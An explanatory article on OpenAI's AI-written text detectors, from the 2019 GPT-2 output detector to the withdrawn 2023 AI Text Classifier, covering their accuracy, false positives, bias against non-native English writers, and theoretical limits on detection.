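# OpenAI's AI-written text detectors, from the GPT-2 output detector to the 2023 classifier

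## How did OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector work, and how accurate was it?

An AI text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. OpenAI has released two. The GPT-2 output detector appeared in November 2019 with the largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had held back for nine months because it feared misuse. The AI Text Classifier followed in January 2023, and OpenAI withdrew it within six months. Both tools used content-based detection, which means judging who or what wrote a text from its words alone. With a text watermark, by contrast, the generator puts a statistical pattern into its word choices as it writes, and a detector with the secret key can test for that pattern. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of where the file's content came from.

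### How a language model picks its words

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The sampling method is the rule for picking one. The 2019 detection work centered on three sampling methods, and *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) defines them exactly. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favor the more likely tokens. Top-K sampling keeps only the K most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to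 at least p.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the", and the model gives "cup" a probability of 50%, "mug" 30%, "pot" 15% and "sink" 5%. At temperature 1, the model picks "sink" one time in twenty. At temperature 0.5, it picks "sink" less than one time in a hundred. Top-K sampling with K = 2 leaves only "cup" and "mug". Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 also keeps "pot", because the probabilities of "cup" and "mug" add up to only 80%.

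Developers cut the list short because the unlikely tokens together make the text worse. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, the paper that introduced nucleus sampling, traces the incoherence of text sampled at temperature 1 to a "tail" of tens of thousands of candidates that each have a very low probability but together come up often enough to derail a passage. The number of tokens worth keeping varies with context from one to about a thousand, so a fixed K will be too generous at some steps and too strict at others. Cutting the tail makes text read better, but human writers do use unlikely words, so it also makes the text statistically odd, which matters for detection.

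An AI-text classifier is a model trained on texts labelled "human" or "machine" to predict which label fits a new text. It usually produces a score, and the user chooses a cut-off above which a text counts as machine-written. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Raising the cut-off lowers both rates, so the detector wrongly flags fewer human-written texts but misses more AI-written ones.

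### Why OpenAI built a detector

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and was trained on WebText, a collection of 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the abuses that concerned OpenAI: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated production of spam, phishing messages and fake posts. OpenAI therefore published only a small version, about 8% of the full size. In May, MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI switched from withholding the model to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. It released a model of 355 million parameters that month, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November. OpenAI wanted the intervals to give people time to study each version, and it hoped for progress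 on detection, among other subjects, before the next stage.

Research suggested that readers would need help to detect GPT-2's writing. OpenAI's August 2019 post cited a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, so the 72% figure overstates how credible the model's unselected output was. It is still a realistic measure of the threat, because someone running a disinformation campaign would also pick the better samples.

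### Counting words

OpenAI started by publishing a dataset for other researchers in May 2019. It contained 250,000 documents from a part of WebText that GPT-2 had not trained on. For each of the four model sizes, it also had 250,000 texts sampled at temperature 1 and another 250,000 sampled with Top-K (K = 40), for a total of two million machine-written texts. There were also smaller sets for validation and testing.

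OpenAI released the data with a deliberately simple detector, which Clark, Radford and Wu described in a short set of notes. The detector counts the single words and pairs of adjacent words in each document, and gives less weight to those that appear in many documents (a scheme called TF-IDF). A logistic regression then multiplies each weighted count by a coefficient fitted to the training data, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability that the text is machine-written. The method does not assess grammar, argument or factual accuracy. Its accuracy for text from each size of GPT-2 model was as follows:

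| GPT-2 model (parameters) | Temperature 1 | Top-K 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355 million | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774 million | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 74.3% | 92.7% |

The results in the right-hand column are impressive for such a crude method. Clark and colleagues attributed them to top-K sampling, which produces text with too few proper nouns and too many pronouns. A particular surname is rarely among the 40 most likely next tokens, whereas "he" or "she" often is. Much of what the baseline detected was therefore a by-product of the sampling method. At temperature 1, which doesn't exclude rare words, its accuracy on the largest model falls to 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

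The detector was about 15% less accurate on short texts of 500 characters, or about one long paragraph. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower body of text, also made detection harder. When OpenAI fine-tuned the full GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the detection rate for Top-K text dropped from 92.7% to 70.2%. Clark and colleagues attributed about half of that drop to length, since reviews are shorter than web pages. The other half is more worrying, because anyone with a copy of the model can fine-tune it.

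### Measuring probability

OpenAI called a second test "zero-shot" because it needed no training on labelled examples. It ran a text through GPT-2 itself, added up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token, and compared the total with a threshold. The idea is that GPT-2 should assign different probabilities to text from a similar language model than to text by a person.

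Human and generated text differ in probability, but the direction of the difference depends on the sampling method. Clark and colleagues found that Top-K text was more probable than human text, while text sampled at temperature 1 was less probable. Top-K sampling with K set to 40 chooses only from the 40 most likely tokens, so it produces fewer unlikely words than a human writer does, whereas sampling at temperature 1 draws freely from the unlikely tokens and produces more. Someone using this test therefore has to know or guess how the suspect text was sampled before deciding whether a high or a low probability is suspicious.

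The same pattern holds for a much later model. Dubois and colleagues generated texts with Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, under 37 sampling settings. They measured each text's perplexity, which is low when each token is easy to predict from the ones before it. The human texts averaged 14.3, while the model's averaged 4.1 at temperature 0.7 and 38.1 at temperature 1.

The zero-shot test was less accurate than a detector based on word counts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full report on the GPT-2 release, gives its accuracy as 83 to 85% on Top-K text, while the notes from May give 81.8%. Using a larger GPT-2 model as the detector improved accuracy little on Top-K text. The smallest model recognized the full model's output as well as the full model itself did, but the full model was rather bad at recognizing the smallest model's output.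 When GPT-2 was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, accuracy fell to 76% for Top-K text and 63% for text generated at temperature 1.

### Fine-tuning RoBERTa

The detector that OpenAI released in November was also trained on labeled examples, but it used a far more capable model, RoBERTa, in place of word counts. Facebook's AI researchers had published RoBERTa earlier that year. It is a language model trained to fill in hidden words in a passage using the context on both sides, and unlike GPT-2, it does not write continuations. OpenAI fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, with 125 million and 355 million parameters, to distinguish the outputs of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from WebText documents.

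OpenAI tested the detector on 5,000 WebText samples and 5,000 GPT-2 samples not used in training. Each sample was 510 tokens long, or roughly 380 words, which is about the most RoBERTa can process at once. The detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2.

That figure depends on which sampling method produced the training texts and which produced the test texts. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports what happened when OpenAI trained detectors on one kind and tested them on another. For the largest GPT-2 the contrast looks like this:

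| Detector trained on | Accuracy on temperature-1 text | Accuracy on Top-K text |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K text | about 50% | about 99% |
| Nucleus text | 94–96% | 94–96% |

The detector trained on Top-K text scored 99% on Top-K text but 50%, the same as random guessing, on text sampled at temperature 1. Both tests used the same human samples, and the detector must have classified nearly all of them correctly to reach 99%. It must therefore have scored 50% on the other test by labeling almost all the temperature-1 text as human. It had learned to detect missing rare words, and text sampled at temperature 1 isn't missing any. Someone who knew which kind of detector was in use could have evaded it by changing one sampling setting.

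The detector trained on nucleus text lost a few points of accuracy on Top-K text but still scored 94 to 96% on all three kinds of text. A likely reason is that nucleus sampling cuts the list of candidate tokens at a different place at each step, so no fixed cut-off gives the text away and the detector has to learn less superficial cues. OpenAI therefore trained the published versions on a mixture of temperature-1 and nucleus text, which "should generalize well" to other sampling methods, according to *GPT-2 Output Detector*, the documentation for the released code.

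Later research gives some reason to doubt how far such generalization extends. Dubois and colleagues tested recent detectors on their 37 settings and measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI-written text above a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Changing only the settings lowered some detectors' scores from 0.99 to 0.01. A detector that scores 0.01 ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round, as the 2019 zero-shot test would have done with its threshold reversed. Detectors that work without labelled training data had the largest drops, and some of the most extreme settings produced nonsense that a reader would spot immediately. But *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) found that, even within a more ordinary range, every method tested lost accuracy as the temperature rose or more tokens could be chosen. Methods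 that track how a text's predictability fluctuates lost accuracy more slowly than those that rely on its overall predictability.

Text length and model size affected the RoBERTa detector in the same way as the baseline. At 100 tokens, or about 75 words, its accuracy was around 90%. Text from larger GPT-2 models was harder to classify, but detectors trained on a larger model's output were more accurate and more robust, so OpenAI trained the released versions on output from its largest GPT-2 model.

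### What 95% accuracy leaves open

A teacher or website moderator who runs a detector mostly wants to know how often it wrongly flags human writing, which the 95% accuracy figure does not show. In a test of 10,000 texts, half of them human-written, 95% accuracy means 500 mistakes. The false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all the mistakes were machine texts the detector missed, to 10%, if all were human texts it flagged.

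How often the detector's flags are correct also depends on the base rate, the share of checked texts that are AI-written, which was one half in OpenAI's test set. If the 500 mistakes split evenly, the detector catches 95% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. A website that ran it on 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, would then flag 95 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so about five out of six flags would be false.

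Applying the 5% figure to other human writing would be an assumption, because the human half of the test came from WebText, which also supplied the human examples in training. School essays, legal letters and posts by people writing in a second language may be quite different from that text, and the test did not measure the classifier's false positive rate on them.

OpenAI had recognized this problem before it released the detector. In its August post, it wrote that a deployed system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate on a variety of generated texts, with very few false positives, and that current methods reached only the low to mid-90s. The example of 10,000 posts supports a requirement that high. A detector that was right 99.9% of the time about both kinds of text would flag about 100 machine-written posts and 10 human-written ones.

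### OpenAI's own verdict

When OpenAI released the detector, it said that 95% was "not high enough accuracy for standalone detection". It wanted people to combine the tool with metadata, human judgment and public education. It acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people trying to evade it, but said it was doing so to support research.

Publishing the detector carried a real risk, because an evader who has it can generate many versions of a text and keep only those that pass. The August post had already named this technique, rejection sampling, as a threat. Against a detector that catches 95% of machine texts, about one attempt in twenty gets through, and generating twenty versions takes little effort. A secret detector would have been harder to evade this way, but outsiders would have been unable to find its weaknesses. Anyone competent could also have trained a similar detector,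 because OpenAI released the full GPT-2 the same day. Microsoft's catalogue of AI models still lists the smaller version, *roberta-base-openai-detector*, as generally available and describes it as a detector of GPT-2 text, though its original purpose passed some years ago.

As part of the 2019 work, the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's research partners, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Detectors caught only a small part of the output. The center's researchers argued that a weak detector could still help an analyst watching a particular account or website, who does not need to classify every text. If a detector flags even 1 or 2% of what one source publishes, that can justify suspecting the source.

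The argument is sound if the detector hardly ever flags human writing. Suppose it flags 20 of a source's 1,000 posts. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, a human writer would get about one flag, so 20 would be very hard to explain by chance. If the rate were 5%, a human writer would get about 50, so 20 wouldn't suggest machine writing. False alarms may also cluster, because one person's posts share a style, and a style that triggers the detector once will tend to do so again. An analyst would need to know the false positive rate for comparable human writers, which the 95% figure doesn't include. Still, a detector set to flag very little can be useful for judging a source with many posts even though it misses most machine-written texts, but not for judging whether one student wrote one essay.

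In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI predicted that content-based detection of single texts would eventually fail as generated text came to match human text. A classifier relies on differences between the two, and training a language model to predict human text better tends to remove them. The baseline results from May were consistent with this at temperature 1, where accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest GPT-2 model to 74% on the largest. With Top-K sampling, accuracy fell only from 97% to 93%, because excluding unlikely words restored a difference that the larger model had come closer to eliminating. Detection in 2019 was therefore easiest on text generated this way, and how long it stayed easy would depend partly on whether people kept using such sampling methods.

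## What was the 2023 AI Text Classifier, and why was it withdrawn?

OpenAI released its second detector, the AI Text Classifier, on January 31, 2023, as a free web page for anyone with an OpenAI account. ChatGPT was then two months old, and students had found that it could answer take-home questions and write essays. O'Brien and Gecker (2023) report in *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* that New York City, Los Angeles and other large school districts had begun to block ChatGPT by the time classes resumed in January. Sciences Po, a university in Paris, warned that students who used it secretly could be banned from higher education.

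Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Lama Ahmad, Scott Aaronson and Jan Leike wrote OpenAI's announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). They hoped that good classifiers could help expose automated misinformation campaigns, academic dishonesty and chatbots posing as people. They also wrote that reliably detecting all AI-written text was impossible, and that their classifier was "not fully reliable".

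### Training on matched pairs

Like the GPT-2 detector, the new classifier was a language model fine-tuned on labeled examples of human and machine writing. The human texts came from Wikipedia, the 2019 WebText collection, and answers people had written to prompts for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI split each text into a prompt and a response, then had various language models write their own responses to the same prompt. Every human text therefore had machine-written counterparts on the same topic, which made it harder for the classifier to rely on differences in subject matter.

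The 2019 detector was trained on output from GPT-2 alone. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (Orenstrakh, Karnalim and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2023 classifier was trained on output from 34 models built by five organizations. OpenAI described the classifier as "significantly more reliable" than the old detector on text from recent AI systems.

Even its makers were unsure what the classifier had learned from these pairs. "We don't fundamentally know what kind of pattern it pays attention to," Leike told O'Brien and Gecker. Teachers had no way to find out why the tool had flagged an essay.

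### Five verdicts

The classifier gave each text a score between 0 and 1, and the web page converted the score into one of five verdicts on whether the text was AI-generated. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* lists the cut-offs, along with the share of texts that received each verdict in OpenAI's "challenge set", a test collection of English texts:

| Verdict | Score | Human-written texts | AI-written texts |
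|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| Unlikely | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% |
| Possibly | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% |
| Likely | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% |

The bottom row shows OpenAI's headline figures, a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%. OpenAI had set the cut-off for "likely" very high to limit false accusations, so the tool missed about three quarters of the AI-written texts.

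The other verdicts carried little information. "Possibly AI-generated" was applied to 21% of human texts and 28% of AI texts, so it was weak grounds for suspicion. A teacher who acted on "possibly" as well as "likely" would have caught 54% of the AI-written texts in this set and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. The scores were also misleading if read as probabilities. In a collection divided evenly between human and AI texts, only about 74% of those scoring above 0.98 would have been AI-written. The web page avoided that misreading by showing users the verdict and not the score.

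OpenAI also reported the AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.97 on a validation set but 0.66 on the challenge set. The older detector fell from 0.95 to 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. For both tools, a good result on familiar material was a poor guide to how they would do elsewhere. Like the GPT-2 detector, the new classifier did worse on text from larger models.

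### The limits OpenAI listed

The announcement listed six limitations. The tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, or roughly 150 to 250 words, and the web page did not accept anything shorter. OpenAI recommended it only for English because it did much worse in other languages, and it was also unreliable on computer code. People could edit AI-written text to evade it. OpenAI could retrain the classifier on successful evasions, but did not know whether detectors or evaders would have the advantage in the long run.

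A detector that relies only on the text also can't reliably identify who wrote something very predictable. OpenAI's example was a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers. A correct list is the same whether a person or a machine wrote it, so the text contains no evidence of its source. Few school assignments are that predictable, but a short factual answer or a standard definition leaves a writer fewer choices than an essay does.

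The remaining two limitations are that the classifier sometimes labeled human writing as AI-written with high confidence, and that it could be "extremely confident in a wrong prediction" on texts very different from its training data. These mistakes weaken the protection that a high cut-off gives, because raising the cut-off removes false accusations with lower scores but not those with scores already close to 1.

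OpenAI had not tested the tool on student essays, disinformation campaigns or chat transcripts, although it had named cheating and disinformation among the intended uses. It also had not thoroughly tested the tool on text that people and AI had written together, as Goodwin later recalled in *OpenAI’s AI Text Classifier no longer available*. A student who rewrites half of a ChatGPT draft produces this kind of text.

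### What a flag was worth

Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays, 20 of them AI-written, and the classifier performs as it did on the challenge set. It would label about 5 of the AI-written essays (26%) and about 7 of the 80 human-written ones (9%) as "likely" AI-generated, so about 58% of the essays it flagged would be human-written. If half the essays were AI-written, it would flag 13 of those and 4 or 5 of the human-written ones, and the false share would fall to about 26%. A teacher usually doesn't know what share of the essays are AI-written, and so can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

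The absence of a flag was also weak evidence that a person wrote the essay. In the first class, about 15 of the 88 unflagged essays are AI-written, or 17%, compared with 20% of all essays in the class.

These figures may not hold for ordinary essays. Researchers choose challenge sets to be hard, so the classifier may have done better on typical schoolwork, but it could also have done worse on writing unlike its training data. The calculation shows what OpenAI's published error rates would have meant in a classroom, and OpenAI had no others to offer for student work.

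### Tests by outsiders in 2023

Some of the missing evidence came from Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, who tested 14 detectors, including both of OpenAI's, mostly in March 2023. Nine researchers each prepared six documents. They wrote one in English and one in another language, which they translated by machine. They had ChatGPT write the other four, then edited one of these by hand and reworded another with Quillbot, an AI paraphrasing tool. None of the human texts had ever been online, so no model could have trained on them. The table shows how many documents each OpenAI tool classified correctly, counting only its most definite verdicts:

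| Documents | AI Text Classifier | GPT-2 detector |
|---|---|---|
| Human, in English | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Human, machine-translated | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| ChatGPT, unaltered | 9 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| ChatGPT, edited by hand | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| ChatGPT, reworded by Quillbot | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| All | 29 of 54 (54%) | 39 of 54 (72%) |

The AI Text Classifier rated none of the 18 human texts as even "possibly" AI-generated. It rated 17 of them "very unlikely" to be AI-generated. Only 5% of human texts in the challenge set received that rating, so these documents were clearly much easier for it to classify. But 18 texts are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 9% of human texts would still flag none in a sample of 18 almost one time in five.

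The classifier often missed AI-written text. It rated 16 of the 36 ChatGPT documents (44%) as unlikely or very unlikely to be AI-generated, while the GPT-2 detector missed 12 (33%) and wrongly flagged two of the machine-translated human texts. The classifier's results were also inconsistent. It gave its strongest verdict to two of nine documents in one batch of unaltered ChatGPT text and to seven of nine in another, although the researchers had produced both batches in the same way. When they uploaded some documents again, the results changed.

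Oddly, the 2019 tool did better than its successor on text from a model released three years after it. The new tool's very high cut-off may partly explain this, but counting "possibly" as a detection raises its score on unaltered text to only 13 of 18. Pegoraro, Kumari and colleagues (2023) found the reverse in *To ChatGPT, or not to ChatGPT*. They used human and ChatGPT answers to questions on subjects such as medicine and finance, choosing the answers most and least similar to each other. The AI Text Classifier caught 31.9% of the ChatGPT answers and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the human ones, close to OpenAI's own figures. A detector from OpenAI's 2019 research caught only 7.2%, with 3.6% false positives.

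The GPT-2 detector did well again on medical abstracts. *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts with detectors* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 50 abstracts from leading medical journals and 50 that ChatGPT wrote from the same titles. The detector's AUROC was 0.94. At the best cut-off, it caught 86% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 6% of the real ones. Human reviewers caught 68% and wrongly flagged 14%.

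But that best cut-off was a score of 1.46% "fake", and Gao and colleagues found it using the same abstracts on which they reported the detector's accuracy. Few users would suspect a text that a detector rated 1.46% fake. Weber-Wulff and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the study, 17 of the 50 generated abstracts scored below 50%, so a 50% cut-off would have missed about a third of them. The old detector could still rank ChatGPT's abstracts above human ones, but users could no longer read its score as the probability that a text was fake.

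The AI Text Classifier gave more uncertain ratings to academic prose. In *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023), a benchmark built on academic writing, it rated 45.3% of human-written computer science abstracts "unclear", 3.7% "possibly" AI-generated, and none "likely". Across these tests, each tool's error rate depended heavily on the kind of text. The results date from early 2023 and apply to the ChatGPT of that time, so they do not show how later detectors perform.

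### Writers in a second language

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum for people preparing for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

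Of the seven detectors, only the GPT-2 detector was OpenAI's. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, so it wrongly flagged at least 18 of the 91, or about 20%. Liang and colleagues did not test the AI Text Classifier, so their result is only a reason to suspect that it had the same bias.

Liang and colleagues traced the problem to vocabulary. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words, which makes their text more predictable, and many detectors treat predictable text as machine-written. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged were significantly more predictable than the rest. To test this, they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate for those essays rose from 5% to 57%.

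The two groups of essays came from different tests and age groups, so the writers' first language was not the only difference between them. The rewriting experiments still make vocabulary a convincing explanation, because they changed the wording of the same essays. However, ChatGPT did the rewriting in both directions, so the simplified American essays contained AI-written wording, and some of the increase in their detection rate may be correct detection. The detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after the rewriting, which is harder to explain away because those essays also contained AI-written wording by then. Students could exploit the same weakness. When the researchers told ChatGPT to rewrite its own college admission essays in literary language, detection rates dropped from as high as 100% to 13% or less.

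### Was it worth releasing?

OpenAI said it released the classifier to find out whether imperfect tools like it were useful. There is a reasonable case for releasing it. Outsiders could test the tool only because it was public, and they found problems OpenAI had not reported, such as its inconsistency on similar documents. OpenAI had also published an unflattering error rate at a time when four companies each claimed to have the best detector on the market, as Weber-Wulff and colleagues noted. Someone investigating a network of suspicious accounts could combine many weak results from the classifier with other evidence, much as the Middlebury researchers had proposed in 2019.

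The case against the classifier is that teachers would treat its verdict as proof. OpenAI warned at launch that a result "should not be the sole piece of evidence", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT's creator releases new tool to detect if something was written*. But that same day, Devin Page, a technology specialist for a Maryland school district, told O'Brien and Gecker that districts like his would probably unblock ChatGPT, especially once OpenAI's detection service was in place. Such a plan assumes that the service works. Weber-Wulff and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, a large group of academics believed the results detectors gave.

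A student falsely accused because of an AI detector also has nothing specific to rebut. A plagiarism checker identifies the source of a copied passage, which both sides can compare with the student's text, but an AI detector has no source to show.

The case against the classifier seems stronger for schools. The benefit of feedback doesn't explain why OpenAI offered the tool for checking student work before measuring how often it wrongly flagged such work. OpenAI could have measured this. Orenstrakh and colleagues built a test from 124 pieces of coursework that students had submitted between 2016 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, so they could be confident that people had written them. A similar test would have given teachers a relevant error rate, or a good reason not to use the tool.

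### The withdrawal

OpenAI withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, less than six months after launch. It announced the withdrawal only in a note added to the top of the January post, which said the tool was no longer available "due to its low rate of accuracy". Goodwin reported that the tool's page showed a "Page Not Found" message. The press noticed the withdrawal a few days later.

OpenAI gave low accuracy as its only reason and published no new measurements. The Decoder pointed out that the tool's unreliability had been public from the start. Perhaps the feedback convinced OpenAI that a tool this inaccurate did more harm than good, but it has not said so. In the same note, OpenAI promised research into "more effective provenance techniques for text" and a way for users to recognize AI-generated audio and images. The second promise probably referred to voluntary commitments that OpenAI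 and other AI companies had just made to the White House.

Silicon Republic's *OpenAI removes tool that could detect when a text is written* (2023) quotes a post by Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales. Walsh argued that if the company that builds the chatbots gives up on detecting their output, despite all its inside information, there is "probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin", which sells plagiarism and AI detection software to universities. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's classifier worked from the finished text and made little use of inside information. Outsiders could also collect ChatGPT's output and train on it, and a company that sells detection software has more reason to keep improving it than one that gives it away.

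Universities kept using AI detectors after OpenAI withdrew its classifier. Turnitin had recently said that its detector had checked 65 million essays in three months and that 98% of its customers had adopted it, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023).

### OpenAI's advice to teachers

After the withdrawal, OpenAI published answers to common questions from educators, including whether AI detectors work. It first answered "In short, no" and added that no tool, including its own, had proved reliable, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI admits that AI writing detectors don’t work*. It later changed the answer to "In short, no, not in our experience", which appears in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits AI Text Detectors Don’t Really Work*.

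By September 2026, the answer in OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* had become "In short, not in our experience". OpenAI now adds that it cannot comment on the usefulness of other developers' tools. This claim is narrower than the original and easier to defend, since OpenAI's experience with its own detectors is weak evidence about products that others built later. However, the page is inconsistent, because further down it still states flatly that detectors cannot accurately identify AI-generated content.

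OpenAI reports that a detector it tried to train labeled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. It also found signs that detectors could disproportionately affect students who had learned English as a second language and students whose writing was formulaic or concise. OpenAI warns teachers against asking ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay, because its answers have no basis in fact.

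OpenAI suggests that instead of using detectors, teachers ask students to share their ChatGPT conversations and cite the tool as a source. This lets honest students show teachers how they used ChatGPT, but it does little to catch students who deny using it.

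## Can any classifier reliably detect AI-written text?

The 2023 classifier may have failed because OpenAI built a weak tool, or because no tool can work by judging a text's words alone. Four months before OpenAI withdrew the classifier, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues made a mathematical case for the second explanation in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023).

### The impossibility argument

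The argument depends on total variation distance, or TV, which measures how much two sources of text differ. For any set of texts, there is a chance that a text by the AI belongs to the set and a chance that a text by a person does. TV is the largest difference between these two chances across all possible sets. It is 0 if the AI and people are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 if they never write the same text.

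The texts that a detector flags are one such collection, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts, however clever its design. Applying this limit at every possible cut-off gives a ceiling on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not far above guessing. With a TV of 0.8, it is 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.98, close to a perfect score of 1. Even then, a detector with a 1% false positive rate could catch at most 81% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

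The theorem holds for any two sources of text, but it doesn't give the TV between human writing and model output. Nobody can compute that directly, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that more advanced models would imitate people more closely and so reduce TV, much as OpenAI had forecast in 2019. Their pessimism about future detection depends on that assumption.

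### What more text can do

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that even a small difference between human and AI writing can be detected with enough text. Suppose a detector flags 60% of an AI's posts and 40% of a person's, which makes it nearly useless on a single post. Over 100 posts, an AI account would collect about 60 flags and a human account about 40. A cut-off at 50 would misjudge about 2% of accounts.

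Their theorem covers the best possible detector. If δ is the TV for a single sample and ε is the AUROC wanted, the number of samples needed is

n = Ω((1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − ε)))

The symbol Ω means "at least on the order of". It leaves out a constant, so the formula shows how the number of samples needed grows, but not the exact number. Halving TV quadruples the number, and raising the target from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles it. As long as TV is above zero, some number of samples will be enough to reach the target.

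This result assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source. Posts on unrelated subjects may be close to independent, but the sentences of an essay aren't, since each one follows from those before it. A second theorem allows for dependence, but requires more samples the more strongly they depend on one another. The assumption of a single source fails when an account's owner writes some posts and generates others.

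The two papers are consistent. The ceiling applies to the text a detector judges at one time, and Chakraborty and colleagues showed that TV rises as the amount of text grows. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier based on word counts improved from an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two texts from the same source together. This result supports the Middlebury researchers' 2019 proposal to judge a source by many posts, but it doesn't help with a single essay.

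### Do better models write more like people?

Sadasivan and colleagues tested their assumption on the four sizes of GPT-2. To make the calculation manageable, they sorted the model's tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of words. The estimated distance between the models' output and WebText shrank as the models grew, and a toy experiment with artificial text gave the same result. But these models had been trained only to predict text, so one would expect the larger ones to match it better.

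Developers train chat models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model to produce answers that people rate highly. These answers need not resemble what people write. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF* (2025), this training improved the answers of Llama-7B, an open model, but also made them longer, more repetitive and easier to detect.

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, found a similar pattern in a benchmark of over six million machine-written texts. All 12 detectors they tested did better on the chat version of the Mistral model than on its base version, which was trained only to predict text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught 95.6% of the chat version's texts but 28.9% of the base version's.

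Recent chat models remain recognizable too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models which company's AI had written a given text. The best three named the right company for at least 97% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If the three companies' models write so differently from one another, they can't all write much like humans. So the assumption that the distance between AI and human writing is shrinking looks wrong for chat models in ordinary use. It may still hold when someone trains or prompts a model to imitate particular people, a case that Sadasivan and colleagues explicitly included.

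### How the GPT-2 detectors aged

The RAID benchmark covers 11 language models and eight kinds of writing, including news, recipes and poetry. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, then measured the share of AI texts it caught:

| Detector | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | All 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, small | 84.0% | 74.7% | 65.4% | 42.4% | 59.1% |
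| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, large | 96.3% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 56.7% |
| Binoculars | 68.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 79.6% |
| Originality | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 85.0% |

The large version of OpenAI's detector was better than the small one on GPT-2 but worse on every later GPT model, probably because it had learned GPT-2's peculiarities more thoroughly. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities that two language models assign to a text, did far better on ChatGPT without training on labeled examples.

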